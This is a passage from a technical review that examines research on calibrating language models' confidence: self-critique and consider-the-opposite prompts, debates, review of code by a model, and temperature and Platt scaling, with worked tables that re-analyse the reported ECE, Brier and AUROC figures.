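Fang and colleagues tested four models on three datasets: MMLU-Pro (academic questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). Average ECE fell by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. They also tested each part of the method separately, along with two other prompts. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

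| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Second query asking whether the answer is correct | 63.4% | 0.218 | 0.236 | 0.668 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 70.0% | 0.221 | 0.233 | 0.683 |
| Record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Record and step-by-step reasoning | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

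Most of the improvement came from reasoning rather than from the record. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered ECE to 0.166, achieving 80% of the full reduction, largely because the models got more answers right. The original prompt asked for an immediate answer, which makes arithmetic much harder. On GSM8K, the full method raised Llama's accuracy from 13% to 82% and Gemma's from 30% to 95%. Excluding these two model-dataset pairs, ECE fell by 35% rather than 58%.

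The difference between the last two rows is the effect of the record itself. Adding the record to step-by-step reasoning lowered ECE in all 12 combinations but also lowered AUROC in 8 of them. Together with accuracy and ECE, the Brier scores imply a minimum resolution that averages 0.014 without the record and 0.013 with it. The true resolution may be higher, but these minimums show no sign that the record added information about which answers were right.

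Even with the full method, the confidences had only a slightly better Brier score than a constant forecast of the model's accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations, by at most about 0.005, and a worse one in the other 4. However, a user would need to know the model's accuracy to make that constant forecast, and the AUROCs show that the confidences contained some information about individual answers.

Two experiments suggest that the models learned little more than that they were overconfident. For Llama, a record of 10 questions worked at least as well as one of 50, although 10 questions can hardly teach a model which subjects it is weak in. The other experiment used a scoring rule that added points for a right answer and subtracted the same number for a wrong one. The paper calls this rule proper, but it isn't, because a model would get the highest expected score by stating maximum confidence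 whenever it thought its answer more likely right than wrong. Yet ECE was only 0.011 higher on average than with the proper rule. The models were probably responding to the written verdicts and averages rather than working out which confidence would earn the most points.

The best evidence that the record does more than lower confidence comes from Gemma. Without step-by-step reasoning, the record raised its average AUROC from 0.558 to 0.651, with gains on all three datasets and almost no change in accuracy. A correction that kept the order of the confidences could have done this only by making some of them equal. Gemma may have been giving nearly the same high confidence to every answer, and the warning may have led it to lower its confidence in those it was already less certain about. But with step-by-step reasoning, the record raised AUROC only from 0.663 to 0.672. For o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B,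 the record alone lowered AUROC.

The study did not compare the record with a formula that rescales confidence. Fang and colleagues excluded such formulas because they need marked answers, but their own method uses 50 marked answers in every run. Fitting a formula to the same 50 answers would show whether the record does anything that simple rescaling can't.

The second query in the table, which asked the model whether its answer was correct and how confident it was in that judgement, is the closest of these prompts to pure self-review. Accuracy stayed the same, ECE fell by 0.093, and AUROC rose in 8 of the 12 combinations. For gpt-oss-20B, AUROC rose on every dataset, from 0.721 to 0.780 on average. This is the strongest evidence here that a model can gain information by reviewing its own answer, though o3-mini's average AUROC did not improve.

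Fact-and-Reflection did worse on these newer models than it did on average. It raised ECE for both o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B, which already reason before they answer.

### Training on written critiques

A critic with access to the right answer has information that a model reviewing its own work lacks. Zong and colleagues used this advantage in a second method, also called CritiCal. A small model answered 2,000 training questions and stated its confidence. GPT-4o then compared each response with a reference solution and wrote a short critique explaining whether the confidence was too high, too low or about right. The researchers fine-tuned the small model to produce these critiques from the question and its own response.

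On StrategyQA, training improved all three measures for both models. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 65.1% to 69.0%, its ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.179, and its AUROC rose from 0.612 to 0.644. The reasoning version improved more, with accuracy rising from 58.5% to 66.8%, ECE falling from 0.261 to 0.176, and AUROC rising from 0.559 to 0.630. On ComparisonQA, training made almost no difference to Qwen2.5 and slightly worsened both ECE and AUROC for the reasoning version. Zong and colleagues suggest that critiques work best when the response contains a chain of reasoning to criticise.

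ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose. On StrategyQA, Qwen2.5's ECE fell by 4.7 points and its accuracy rose by 3.9, while the reasoning version's ECE fell by 8.5 and its accuracy rose by 8.3. On MATH-Perturb, Qwen2.5's ECE fell by 2.1 points and its accuracy rose by 2.2. When Qwen2.5 was trained on StrategyQA and tested on MATH-Perturb, its ECE fell by 3.8 points and its accuracy rose by 4.3. The simplest explanation is that the models got more answers right while their average confidence hardly changed.

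The higher AUROCs suggest that the models also became better at telling which answers were right, but the evidence is weak. With only 229 questions, chance could easily explain Qwen2.5's gain of 0.032, and the reasoning version's gain of 0.071 is borderline. Some of the gain may also come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the critiques. Training Qwen2.5 instead to state 80% confidence in answers it had got right and 20% in those it had got wrong raised its AUROC on StrategyQA to 0.629, a gain about half as large as that from written critiques.

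## Experiments with consider-the-opposite prompts

A consider-the-opposite prompt requires a model to give reasons why its answer might be wrong, or other answers that might be right, whereas a self-critique prompt allows it to conclude that its answer was fine. The idea comes from psychology, and *Known Unknowns* (2015) lists it as one of the techniques that tend to improve people's calibration.

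### What the human studies measured

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, investigated why people are overconfident. People might sense how likely they are to be right but report too high a number, which a fixed rescaling would correct. Or they might neglect evidence against the answer they favour. In that case, making them consider that evidence should reduce their overconfidence and also change which answers they feel sure of, which would raise resolution.

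In the first experiment, volunteers chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and gave a probability from 50 to 100% that their choice was right. They answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. The researchers applied Murphy's decomposition to the pooled answers of 68 people.

| Measure | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons |
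|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Reliability error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.233 | 0.221 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

The fall in reliability error was statistically significant. Resolution doubled and accuracy rose, but neither change was significant. If the figures are taken at face value, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, 4.0 from more right answers and 2.3 from lower confidence. People listed their reasons before they chose, so the exercise could have improved their choices.

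The second experiment came closer to a pure consider-the-opposite instruction. Another 200 volunteers chose an answer first, then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. A supporting reason made almost no difference. A contradicting reason significantly lowered reliability error, from 0.015 to 0.009. Writing one reason of each kind lowered it from 0.012 to 0.006, but this change was not significant. Both drops were the same size, so there is little evidence that adding a supporting reason weakens the effect. Koriat and colleagues did not report resolution for this experiment, so it is unclear from the results whether a contradicting reason helps even people separate right answers from wrong ones.

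The phrase comes from *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), a study of social judgement. People with firm views on capital punishment evaluated research on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way had its results favoured the other side. A second experiment looked at how people test a hunch about a stranger's personality. Neither experiment measured calibration or discrimination, because the outcomes were attitudes, ratings and choices of question rather than probabilities that could be checked against a right answer. Papers on language models often cite this work for the claim that considering alternatives reduces overconfidence, but Koriat and colleagues provide more direct evidence.

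### Asking for several guesses

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) brought the consider-the-opposite idea to language models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They asked models for their two or four best guesses, with a probability for each, and took the most likely guess as the answer. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on trivia, science questions (SciQ) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Asking for four guesses instead of one lowered ECE for all five models on both SciQ and TruthfulQA. For GPT-4 on SciQ, ECE fell from 0.201 to 0.056.

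The study also applied temperature scaling to every method and reported the Brier score afterwards, which comes close to the third of the four checks. GPT-4's rescaled Brier score on SciQ worsened from 0.165 to 0.185 with four guesses. Across the ten combinations, the rescaled score improved in seven and worsened in three. The study's measure of discrimination rose in two and fell in seven. This measure is the average accuracy on a model's most confident answers as the cut-off varies, so unlike AUROC, it also depends on overall accuracy.

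Some of the fall in ECE may occur simply because the probabilities of four competing guesses should add up to no more than 100%, which leaves less for the first guess.

### Supplying wrong answers alongside the right one

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) supplied models with alternative answers. Nine models answered factual questions freely, then answered the same questions by choosing from four options. The options always included the right answer, along with three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. Chhikara says that considering the opposite inspired the design, and reports reductions in ECE of up to about 90%.

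The options also make the task much easier. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, average accuracy rose from 12% without options to 53% with them, though random guessing among the options would give 25%.

Chhikara reports accuracy and ECE but not average confidence, which can be estimated from them. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives average confidence. The table shows these estimates for four of the models on SimpleQA.

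| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% → 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 83% → 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% → 65% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 82% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 13% → 56% | 0.760 → 0.239 | 89% → 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% → 50% | 0.631 → 0.285 | 70% → 79% |

On average across the nine models, ECE fell by 43 points and accuracy rose by 41, so lower confidence explains only about 2 points of the improvement. On FaVIQ, a dataset of medium difficulty, higher accuracy accounts for 26 of the 29 points by which ECE fell. These estimates are approximate, partly because the models declined to answer some questions, but an error of a point or two would not change the conclusion.

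Giving the models options makes the questions easier, which brings accuracy closer to the stated confidence. This is a third way to lower ECE, besides compressing confidence and better separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 80% confidence on every SimpleQA question would have an ECE of 0.68 for free answers and 0.27 with options, almost exactly matching the actual averages of 0.70 and 0.27. Without AUROC or Brier scores, the study can't show that the models did any better than that.

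The prompts may have encouraged this steady confidence. Both contained worked examples that gave 91% confidence that Paris is the capital of France and 87% that Oregon lies between Washington and California. A model that copied these examples would rarely report confidence much above 90%.

That might also explain an odd result on TriviaQA, where the options raised GPT-4o's ECE from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara attributes the rise to inflated confidence. But GPT-4o got 95.5% of those questions right, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.045 of the 0.083, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

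A cleaner test would keep the four options in both conditions and ask the model to argue for the rejected ones in only one. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) uses prompts with counterarguments, and its reliability diagrams show somewhat better calibration for GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, it combines counterarguments with two other kinds of query, so the diagrams don't isolate the effect of the counterarguments.

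### Debates against an equal opponent

Debates between two models make it possible to measure overconfidence without knowing which side is right. One side must lose, so the two sides' confidence in winning should average 50%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used this in three-round debates among ten models on six policy motions. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning.

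The debaters' average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. When models debated copies of themselves, it rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Hearing the other side's case made the debaters more confident, whereas Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma reacted too strongly to an adviser who disagreed. This may be because a debater has to defend its side and a model receiving advice does not.

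The researchers then tried several changes to the prompt:

- **Considering defeat:** the model had to think about why it would win and also why its opponent could. Confidence rose by only 3.05 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 10 or 11 points in the ordinary debates.
- **Changing perspective:** a prompt that had the model reason from other points of view limited the rise to 5.7 points.
- **A stronger opponent:** models that believed they faced a highly skilled debater, but in fact faced a copy of themselves, became 6.7 points more confident.
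- **Stating the odds:** the prompt told models debating copies of themselves that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Average opening confidence was 50.0% instead of 64.1%, though it still rose to 57.1% by the end.

Prompting models to consider defeat slowed the growth of their overconfidence but did little to lower its starting level. Their average confidence at the end was 70%, still 20 points too high.

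Telling the models the odds completely corrected their average opening confidence, but it did so by giving them the base rate. OpenAI's o3-mini then stated exactly 50% every time, like the forecaster who gives the base rate for every event. Not every model was calibrated, since Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% and GPT-4o-mini 57%, but such deviations cancelled out in the overall average.

These data can't show whether either prompt changed resolution, because there is no reliable record of who won. The AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. They favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. If that reflects a real advantage, an informed debater would state 70% when opposing the motion and 30% when proposing it. Those forecasts would also average 50%, but unlike a constant 50%, they would help predict the winner.

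### Estimating confidence without answering

Another approach is to reduce the influence of a model's answer on its confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this by asking a model to estimate how many of ten questions it could get right. They used a separate prompt to ask for the answers.

The study tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology at three levels of difficulty. The fairest comparison is a prompt that asked for the same estimate out of ten but had the model answer the questions at the same time. Asking for the estimate without the answers lowered the average ECE across the nine combinations of subject and level from 0.247 to 0.145 for Llama, from 0.387 to 0.138 for Claude and from 0.179 to 0.132 for GPT-4o.

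Most of the improvement looks like a general drop in confidence. The largest gains came on expert questions, where the models were most overconfident. In college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% right, the method raised Llama's ECE from 0.050 to 0.171 and Claude's from 0.079 to 0.171. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make models underconfident on easy tasks.

GPT-4o's confidence followed difficulty more closely than before, so the method may have helped separate hard sets of questions from easy ones, which could raise a pooled AUROC. Within a batch, AUROC is always 0.5 because all ten questions share one estimate.

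The study also reports inconsistent results for GPT-4o on 100 SimpleQA questions. The reported accuracy is 36%, average confidence is 25% and ECE is 0.06, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.11 here.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, who described the "ownership bias", based a correction for models' confidence on it. They put the answer in the user's message instead of the model's own turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. On the 57-subject exam, they tested all four options of every question in both places, so the two conditions had identical answers, exactly a quarter of which were right.

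The size of the effect depended on how they asked for confidence. The table gives averages over the six open-weight models.

| Way of asking | ECE, model's answer → user's answer | Brier score, model's answer → user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.288 → 0.190 | 0.297 → 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.608 → 0.429 | 0.547 → 0.352 |
| Seven phrases, "very low" to "very high" | 0.501 → 0.240 | 0.433 → 0.181 |

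The paper's headline figure, an improvement in calibration of up to 26%, comes from the last row and means 26 percentage points of ECE. Calibration also improved on open-ended questions, school arithmetic and common misconceptions. With GPT-5.2, ECE fell by 0.08 to 0.11.

Because there are three wrong options for every right one, any drop in confidence helps. Depending on how the model was asked, its confidences in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the answer was presented as its own, and between 135% and 243% when it was presented as the user's. A constant forecast of 25% would score 0.188. Only the seven-phrase scale beats that, and only when the answer is presented as the user's.

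Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, but their figures for the seven phrases give a lower bound on resolution. Each phrase falls into its own bin, so the earlier formula applies. Averaged over the six models, this lower bound rises from about 0.01 to 0.07. For the two Qwen models, it reaches 0.14 out of a possible 0.188.

This suggests, but does not prove, that the method does more than lower confidence. The true resolution may already have been high when the answer appeared as the model's own, but hidden by a larger reliability error. The researchers' plots, which pool the models, show no clear separation between right and wrong options. Rating all four options also tests whether a model can find the right one, which is different from detecting when its chosen answer is wrong.

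The four checks give this result for the two methods:

| Check | Confidence without answering | Answer presented as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | Nearly: separate prompts, with similar accuracy | Yes |
| Higher AUROC or resolution within a dataset | Not shown, and impossible within a batch | Suggested by the floor on resolution for the seven phrases |
| Better than an order-preserving correction | Not tested | Not tested |
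| Uncertainty of the paired difference | Not given with the main results | Tested; most differences in ECE are significant |

Neither method needs marked answers, so both could help a user who has none. The evidence is stronger for presenting the answer as the user's, and that method also gives a separate confidence for each answer.

### "Could you be wrong?"

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes the simplest of these prompts, a follow-up question after the model has answered. It is related to the premortem, in which people imagine that a decision has failed and explain why. Forecasting researchers have also tried premortems on language models.

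Hills demonstrated the question on ChatGPT-4o in three conversations:

- The model had sorted words such as "home" and "salary" between the names Sara and John. Asked if it could be wrong, it pointed out that it had followed gender stereotypes.
- It had answered a medical question about a disorder of an invented organ. The follow-up led it to remark that the disorder appeared to be fictional.
- It had explained the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily or are less satisfied when they have more options. Only after the follow-up did it mention the evidence against the effect.

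Hills ran each conversation more than ten times with consistent results, and saw similar behaviour in three other models. The second and third cases show that the question can bring out relevant knowledge missing from the first answer, which an increase in resolution would require.

The demonstrations did not measure the model's confidence before and after the question, so they provide no evidence about calibration. They also used only cases with something to criticise. In the first two, the model's reply began by agreeing that it could be wrong. If it would say the same about a correct answer, the reply would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Testing this would take a set of right and wrong answers, with the model's confidence in each recorded before and after the question.

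### Looking for bugs

None of these experiments splits the Brier score into its components before and after a prompt that only asks a language model why its answer might be wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a prompt that tells a model to look for faults in a piece of code.

Three models attempted 100 software tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the proposed code change and estimated the probability that it worked. The standard prompt asked whether the change was correct, and the adversarial prompt told the reviewer to find bugs first. The reviewer judged the same code under both prompts, so the choice of prompt could not affect whether the code worked.

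To separate general caution from a better ordering, the researchers compared how far confidence fell for changes that worked and for changes that failed.

| Measure, standard → adversarial | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
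| Drop in confidence, working code | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Drop in confidence, failing code | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

ECE fell by about the same amount for all three models, but for different reasons. GPT's reviewer became equally cautious about good and bad code. Rescaling its standard estimates with a fitted formula brought ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the adversarial prompt. An ECE that low on 100 tasks probably means the formula moved nearly every estimate close to the base rate.

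For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on failing code than on passing code, and AUROC rose. In one example, a standard reviewer gave 85% to a plausible one-line fix that in fact failed. The adversarial reviewer traced the new field through the code, found that a later function would leave it out of the output, and gave 25%.

However, neither of these gains is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), with only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes. The adversarial reviewers also took 23 steps on average, compared with 13 for the standard ones, so the extra inspection may matter more than the instruction to find fault. Even with the adversarial prompt, every Brier score is worse than the score from always forecasting the model's success rate.

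Kaddour and colleagues also asked each model to predict success from the task description and the existing code, before anyone had written a solution. Claude's AUROC was 0.64, the same as after an adversarial review of the finished code, which makes the gain for Claude look even smaller. GPT's was 0.62, higher than with either kind of review.

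## Temperature scaling and other corrections after the fact

In Byun and colleagues' experiments with medical images, a formula fitted to graded answers lowered ECE much further than any prompt did. Such formulas change only the confidence, not the model or the prompt. The most popular one, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number.

### How temperature scaling works

A model that chooses among options first computes a raw score for each, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, T, before the conversion:

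probability of option k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zₖ is the logit of option k, and the sum runs over all the options. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The option with the largest logit stays ahead, so the model's answers don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe the usual way to choose T:

1. Collect fresh questions with known answers and record the model's logits for each option.
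2. For a candidate T, compute the probabilities and their average logarithmic score.
3. Search for the T with the best score.
4. Use that T on all new questions.

Someone who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. For a stated confidence p, the two options are "right" and "wrong", so this divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T. At T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%.

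Mattei and Loureiro prove that the search in step 3 is easy, because the score is a convex function of 1/T. But if the model answers every question in the set correctly, the score keeps improving as T approaches zero, which would make the model fully confident in everything. This can happen just because the set is too small, and one remedy they give is to keep T at 1 or above.

They trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. For yes-or-no forecasts, 1/T is what medical statisticians call the calibration slope, fitted without the usual intercept.

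### The pull is towards 50%

As T grows, temperature scaling moves the probabilities towards an even split among the options, which is 50% for yes-or-no confidence. People often describe this as shrinking confidence towards the base rate, but the base rate does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right and its stated confidence is always above 50%. No value of T can bring any of those confidences below 50%, so ECE can't fall below 0.20.

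In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, to name the type of tissue in 10,004 microscope images. It got 40.6% right, yet never stated less than 90% confidence on the images used to fit the temperature, T. The search for T ran to its upper limit of 200.

Their proof shows why. Let z be the log-odds of a stated confidence, and let σ be the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. When 1/T increases, the total logarithmic score changes at the rate

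Σ z σ(z/T) over wrong answers − Σ z σ(−z/T) over right answers

If every confidence is above 50%, every z is positive. The first sum is then at least half the total log-odds of the wrong answers, and the second is at most half the total for the right ones. For MedGemma, the total was 16,336 for the wrong answers and 10,947 for the right ones, so the rate is positive at every T, and raising T always improves the score.

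At T = 200, MedGemma's logarithmic score improved from 2.091 to 0.695. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.693, and always stating the model's accuracy as the confidence would score about 0.675. Nearly all the confidences were close to 50%, still about 10 points too high.

The ordinary Gemma 3 model, with 35.5% accuracy, also reached the limit and scored 0.694. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for MedGemma's, yet the two models look equally uninformative by that score. Temperature scaling preserved Gemma 3's better ordering but squeezed its confidence into a range so narrow that the score hardly reflected that ordering.

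### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds an intercept:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + c

The slope a scales the log-odds, as 1/T does, and the intercept c shifts them all by the same amount. For the model with 30% accuracy, a = 0 and c = −0.85 would give every answer 30% confidence. A positive slope with a suitable intercept can lower the average confidence to 30% while keeping the answers' ranking by confidence.

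Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never falls as confidence rises. It assumes no particular formula and uses the same merging procedure as the CORP method.

The table applies all three corrections to the earlier example, in which a model gives 90% confidence to 80 answers and gets 52 of them right, and gives 70% confidence to another 20 and gets 8 right.

| Correction | Fitted values | 90% becomes | 70% becomes | ECE | Brier score |
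|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 70% | 0.26 | 0.298 |
| Temperature scaling | T = 3.96 | 63.5% | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.235 |
| Platt scaling | a = 0.76, c = −1.05 | 65% | 40% | 0 | 0.230 |
| Isotonic regression | two steps | 65% | 40% | 0 | 0.230 |

Resolution stays at 0.010 and AUROC at 0.583 in every row. Temperature scaling can't lower the weaker group's confidence to its success rate of 40%. The other two corrections fit perfectly, but only because there are two confidence levels and each correction is scored on the same answers used to fit it.

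The more flexible methods fit noise more easily, which can make their corrections less reliable on new data. Isotonic regression is the most prone to this, and it can also merge confidence levels that really differ in accuracy. Temperature scaling estimates only one number, so it is the safest choice when there are few marked answers, provided that average confidence and accuracy are on the same side of 50%.

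The choice of formula matters less if an earlier step has already corrected the overall level of confidence. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) compared temperature scaling with beta calibration, a more flexible order-preserving formula, on scores from a regression whose intercept had already made that correction. Each method had the lower ECE in four of the eight comparisons.

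### When temperature changes the order

With two options, the higher probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, so dividing every gap by the same temperature T keeps the questions in the same order of confidence. With three or more options, the order can change.

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2.9, −10 | 0.525 | 0.487 |
| 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.527 | 0.370 |

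The model is slightly more confident on the second question than on the first at T = 1, but much less confident at T = 5, because both of the second question's other options gain probability. On the first question, only one other option is plausible, and the third still has less than 4% at T = 5.

Temperature scaling leaves the answers to both questions unchanged, but it can slightly raise or lower AUROC across a multiple-choice test set. The new top probability depends on all the logits, not just the old top probability, so the proof that a function of the old top probability alone can't raise resolution does not apply. Any change in AUROC still comes from information the model had already computed.

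### Six models as content moderators

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open models on about 1,400 texts, including posts and prompts, from seven safety benchmarks. Half of the texts were harmful, and the models had to decide whether to flag each one. Hu computed confidence from the probabilities of the two option tokens, then fitted one T per model on half of the texts and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits.

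The last column shows how the error rate changes if a person reviews the half of the items with the lowest confidence and the model decides the rest.

| Model | T | ECE before → after | Error rate, all items → most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 → 0.038 | 13.6% → 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 → 0.037 | 17.3% → 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 → 0.051 | 20.5% → 8.4% |
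| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 → 0.035 | 25.5% → 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 → 0.048 | 32.2% → 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 → 0.118 | 46.4% → 33.2% |

Scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It didn't change the error rates in the last column, because with only two options it can't change how the answers rank by confidence. ECE is a poor guide to the quality of that ranking. The larger Qwen model and OLMo started with the same ECE, but review cuts Qwen's error rate by two thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter.

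Before scaling, the models' stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 had a lower ECE than their token probabilities in all six cases. But the token probabilities ranked the errors better in all six, and after scaling they had the lower ECE in five. Someone who chose between the two by ECE before scaling would have kept the less informative one.

Llama's remaining ECE of 0.118 is probably due to over-flagging. It flagged 85% of the harmless items, so its confidence should have been much lower when it flagged an item than when it didn't, but temperature scaling applies the same T to both. Platt scaling applied to the probability of a flag could lower the confidence of flags and raise the confidence of decisions not to flag. That would change how the decisions rank by confidence, and it could also reverse some of them.

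### The temperature used for writing text

Programs that generate text also have a setting called temperature. The program divides the logits of every possible next token by this number before drawing one, and users adjust it by hand to make the text more or less varied. This setting changes what the model writes, whereas temperature scaling after the fact changes only the confidence in a finished answer. Some papers use the same name for both. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses "temperature scaling" to mean generating solutions at several temperatures so that the model solves more problems.

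Mattei and Loureiro show that the theory is weaker for text. Although a higher temperature always spreads the probabilities more evenly for a single choice among options, it can concentrate them for a sequence of tokens, because the program rescales each token's probabilities separately rather than those of whole texts.

Their example has two tokens, each 0 or 1. At temperature 1, the first token is 1 with probability 51%. If it is 1, the second token is also 1 with probability 51%, but if it is 0, the second is almost certain to be 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the probability that the first token is 0 from 40% to 48%, which makes the second token more predictable on average. The entropy of the pair, a measure of its variety, falls slightly from 1.55 to 1.52 bits.

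This matters when confidence comes from agreement among sampled answers, because the temperature then affects which answers are sampled. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how evenly the responses were spread across the groups. The table gives the AUROC of this measure for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The answer being judged was the one the model gives when it always chooses the most likely token, so none of these temperatures can change it.

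| Questions | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | One fitted T | A fitted T for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 | 0.834 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 | 0.740 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.575 |

One fitted temperature gave the best ranking on all three datasets. This is consistent with the invariance proof, because a new temperature produces new samples, and the agreement among them can't be calculated from the old agreement. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, though, the conventional setting of 0.5 gave most of the gain over T = 1 without fitting.

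### A temperature for each question

A temperature that varies with the question can add resolution by using information such as the question's subject. In the example of 100 answers, suppose that half of the 80 answers with 90% confidence are about history, and 75% of those are right, while the other half are about law, and 55% of those are right. Setting T = 2 for history lowers confidence to 75%, and setting T = 11 for law lowers it to 55%. Resolution rises from 0.010 to 0.018. If the other 20 answers get T = 10, which puts their confidence at 52%, AUROC rises from 0.583 to 0.65.

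*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) proposes using a separate temperature for each input to an image classifier. It argues that a single temperature usually lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to language models, using a small network to predict a temperature for each token.

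Lamb and colleagues tested that token-level method and report the results in the last column of their table. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.834, well above the 0.755 at T = 1 but below the 0.849 from one fitted temperature. On SQuAD, it did worse than no fitting. They attribute this to overfitting on words that carry little meaning.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) also found that a separate temperature for each item did not improve on a single temperature in any of eight settings, and in one it raised ECE from 0.116 to 0.131. The method predicted each temperature from four features of the logits, such as the top option's lead, so it used no information about the item beyond the logits. The study measured calibration against disagreement among human annotators, which those features predict poorly.

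Using information about the question can help a correction separate right answers from wrong ones. Mbacke and colleagues first applied one temperature to GPT-4.1's confidence on Natural Questions, which lowered ECE from 0.322 to 0.016 and left AUROC at 0.715. They then trained a simple classifier that also used the model's record on the 20 most similar marked questions and the agreement among 20 extra responses. AUROC rose to 0.774, with an ECE of 0.029.

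Most of that gain seems to depend on the extra responses. A version that used only the original confidence and the record on similar questions had an AUROC of 0.735. Across three GPT-4.1 models and four datasets, it raised AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of 0.015 over all 12.

A simpler compromise is to use one temperature for each group of questions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) does this for Laya, the model built to return probabilities. One group needed a total temperature of 2.10, but the software had applied 0.50. Questions with three to five options needed a lower temperature than the one in use. A single correction would have made one of these groups worse. For questions with two options, separate temperatures don't change how answers rank by confidence within each group, so they can improve AUROC only when the groups are pooled.

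### Why recalibration can be worth having anyway

The best argument for these formulas is that many decisions depend on whether a probability is above a fixed threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10 and a person can check an answer, without error, for $2. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20%, so the system should act alone only on answers with more than 80% confidence.

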